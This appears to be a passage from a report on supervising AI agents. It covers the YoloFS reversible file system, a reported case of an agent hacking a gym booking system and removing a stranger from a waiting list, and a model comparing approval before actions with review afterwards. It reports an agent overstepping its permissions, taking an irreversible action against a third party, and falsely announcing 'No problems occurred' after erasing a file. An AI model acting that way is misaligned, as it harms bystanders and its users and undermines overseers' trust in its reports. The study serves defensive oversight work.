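The agent often did not help users discover the damage. In one report, an agent announced "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. A user who believed this would have no reason to look for a backup while one still existed.

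### Holding changes until someone accepts them

Zhong and colleagues propose that the file system, the part of the computer that stores and retrieves files, should keep an agent's changes reversible. Their version, YoloFS, works in three ways:

- It holds every change in a separate area and leaves the original files alone until the user accepts the result. The agent can't accept its own changes.
- It saves a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command changed, so the agent can go back if something looks wrong.
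- It asks the user before the agent opens a file in a sensitive place, because nobody can undo the reading of a secret.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage. For example, a program meant to tidy the layout of code also deleted documents. Without YoloFS, Claude Code stopped to ask the user in one task and let the damage happen in the other ten. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three it accepted the changes, but the original files were still safe.

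Those three tasks show where the method still depends on a person. In one, a script copied a program's source code to a new place and deleted the original. Claude mentioned the deletion but took it for a normal part of releasing software. A user might think the same, and the study did not test whether people would reject the change. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a list of changed files was easy to read.

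YoloFS did not slow down ordinary work much. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. It needed the user's attention 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. These results support the argument for setting limits and reviewing later.

But YoloFS protects only files on the user's computer. It would not have saved the deleted branches, which were on a server, and it can't recall an email. Restoring an agent's own state can also cause harm. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which restored agents repeated actions that had already taken effect, including payments.

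### A stranger's place on a waiting list

In August 2026, a case in Australia showed that quick and honest reporting does not make harm reversible. ABC News broke the story, and *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier on Security, 2026) retells it. A man named Andrew had asked an agent to book gym classes for him, and it soon told him it had found a way to book much further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that, as a test, it had removed the person in first place.

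Sharma's *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (2026) identifies the agent as OpenClaw, running on Anthropic's Claude, and notes that Andrew never asked it to remove anyone. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that when he asked it to reverse the removal, it answered, "Bad news – I can't add them back". Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), published a notice the next day citing the case as an example of an agent achieving what a user wants in a way the user did not approve.

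Andrew had almost everything a supervisor needs after an agent has acted. He learned of the action promptly, the report included the important fact, and he wanted to put things right. He could not, because the booking system had let the agent remove a stranger but would not let it put the stranger back. Gym staff could perhaps have restored the place, but only if Andrew had told them.

An approval prompt that read "Remove another customer from the waiting list" would probably have stopped this, since it takes no expertise to see the problem. So would a rule against changing anything that belongs to someone else. The classifier in auto mode is instructed not to treat a question such as "can we fix this?" as permission. An agent could also check that it can restore something before removing it, for example by trying both steps on its own user's booking.

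### When later review prevents more loss than approval

Approval and later review can be compared by how much loss each one prevents. Suppose a harmful action would cost an amount L if nobody corrected it. If a person approving actions catches a share a of the harmful ones, approval prevents a × L on average, because a refused action does no damage. A reviewer who catches a share r can save only the part that is still recoverable, q. Review therefore prevents r × q × L. Since L appears on both sides, it cancels, and review prevents more loss than approval when

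r × q > a

This example uses the hired testers' catch rate of 13.6% as a, for approval, and assumes that r, for review, is 50%. If 80% of the loss is recoverable, review prevents 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of it, about three times as much as approval. If only 10% is recoverable, review prevents 5%, and approval is better even though it misses most of the errors. The two are equal when q, the recoverable share, is 13.6/50, or about 27%.

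The reports of file damage give a rough estimate of q. If easy recoveries count as complete, difficult ones as half and the rest as zero, then q = 0.31 + 0.29/2, or about 46%, and review would prevent about 23% of the loss. This assumes that every report involved the same amount of loss. The permanent losses were probably among the worst, which would lower the figure.

The assumed 50% catch rate for review may also be too high. People fixed 39% of the silent errors in the Python experiment and caught 13 of 24 wrong answers when they had the web agent's record, but they knew that checking was their job. A user who glances at a one-line report might catch only 5% of errors, and review would then do worse than approval even if every error could be undone. The two catch rates should also refer to the same kind of error, and the testers' 13.6% covers only clearly dangerous commands.

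The rule can also be used to compare later review with an automatic check. Auto mode blocked 89% of the testers' dangerous commands, and a reviewer who catches half the errors can't match that even if all the loss is recoverable. On the ambiguous requests written by Ji and colleagues, auto mode stopped only 19% of the actions that went too far. There, the same reviewer would prevent more loss than auto mode if more than 38% of the loss were recoverable.

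A team can use both approval before an action and review after it. If approval stops a share a and someone reviews whatever gets through, together they prevent a + (1 − a) × r × q. With approval at 13.6% and 80% of the loss recoverable, they prevent 48%. This assumes that errors which slip past approval are no harder to catch later, but they may well be, since a command that looked harmless in a prompt can look just as harmless in a log.

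### How delay lowers the recoverable share

The recoverable share of a loss usually falls until the error is corrected, because colleagues discard old copies, backups expire, and people start using the wrong result. For example, if 80% of a loss is recoverable at first and that share halves every four hours, 20% is recoverable after eight hours.

| Delay before correction | Recoverable share | Loss prevented by a 50% review |
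|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 40% |
| 4 hours | 40% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 10% |
| 12 hours | 10% | 5% |

Approval at 13.6% becomes the better choice once the reviewer waits a little over six hours to read the report. Among equally skilled reviewers, one who reads it over lunch does better than the approver, while one who leaves it until the next morning does worse.

Real losses rarely shrink this smoothly. The deleted branches can be fully recovered until the last copy is gone. An email to a customer can't be recalled almost from the moment it is sent, so reviewing it sooner helps very little.

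Part of the delay passes before there is any report to read. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, errors usually entered early. In the 88 runs where they could measure the timing, the typical error entered 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible after another 67% of the run. In a run of 120 actions, that would mean an error at about action 22 and a visible failure at about action 102. Almost none of these runs affected anything outside the agents' own workspace, so they show how long errors can stay hidden but not how much harm the delay caused.

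In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven of those. An independent check of this evidence during the run could reveal errors sooner without requiring a person to watch.

Another way to deal with delay is to stop the recoverable share, q, from falling. If software holds an agent's changes until somebody accepts them, q stays close to 100% however late the review is, and a reviewer who catches half the errors prevents about half the loss. In the 12-hour case, the same reviewer prevents ten times as much loss as before. The same idea works for some actions outside the user's computer. A server can keep deleted branches for 30 days, and a mail program can hold each message for ten minutes, although the hold helps only if somebody reads the report within that time.
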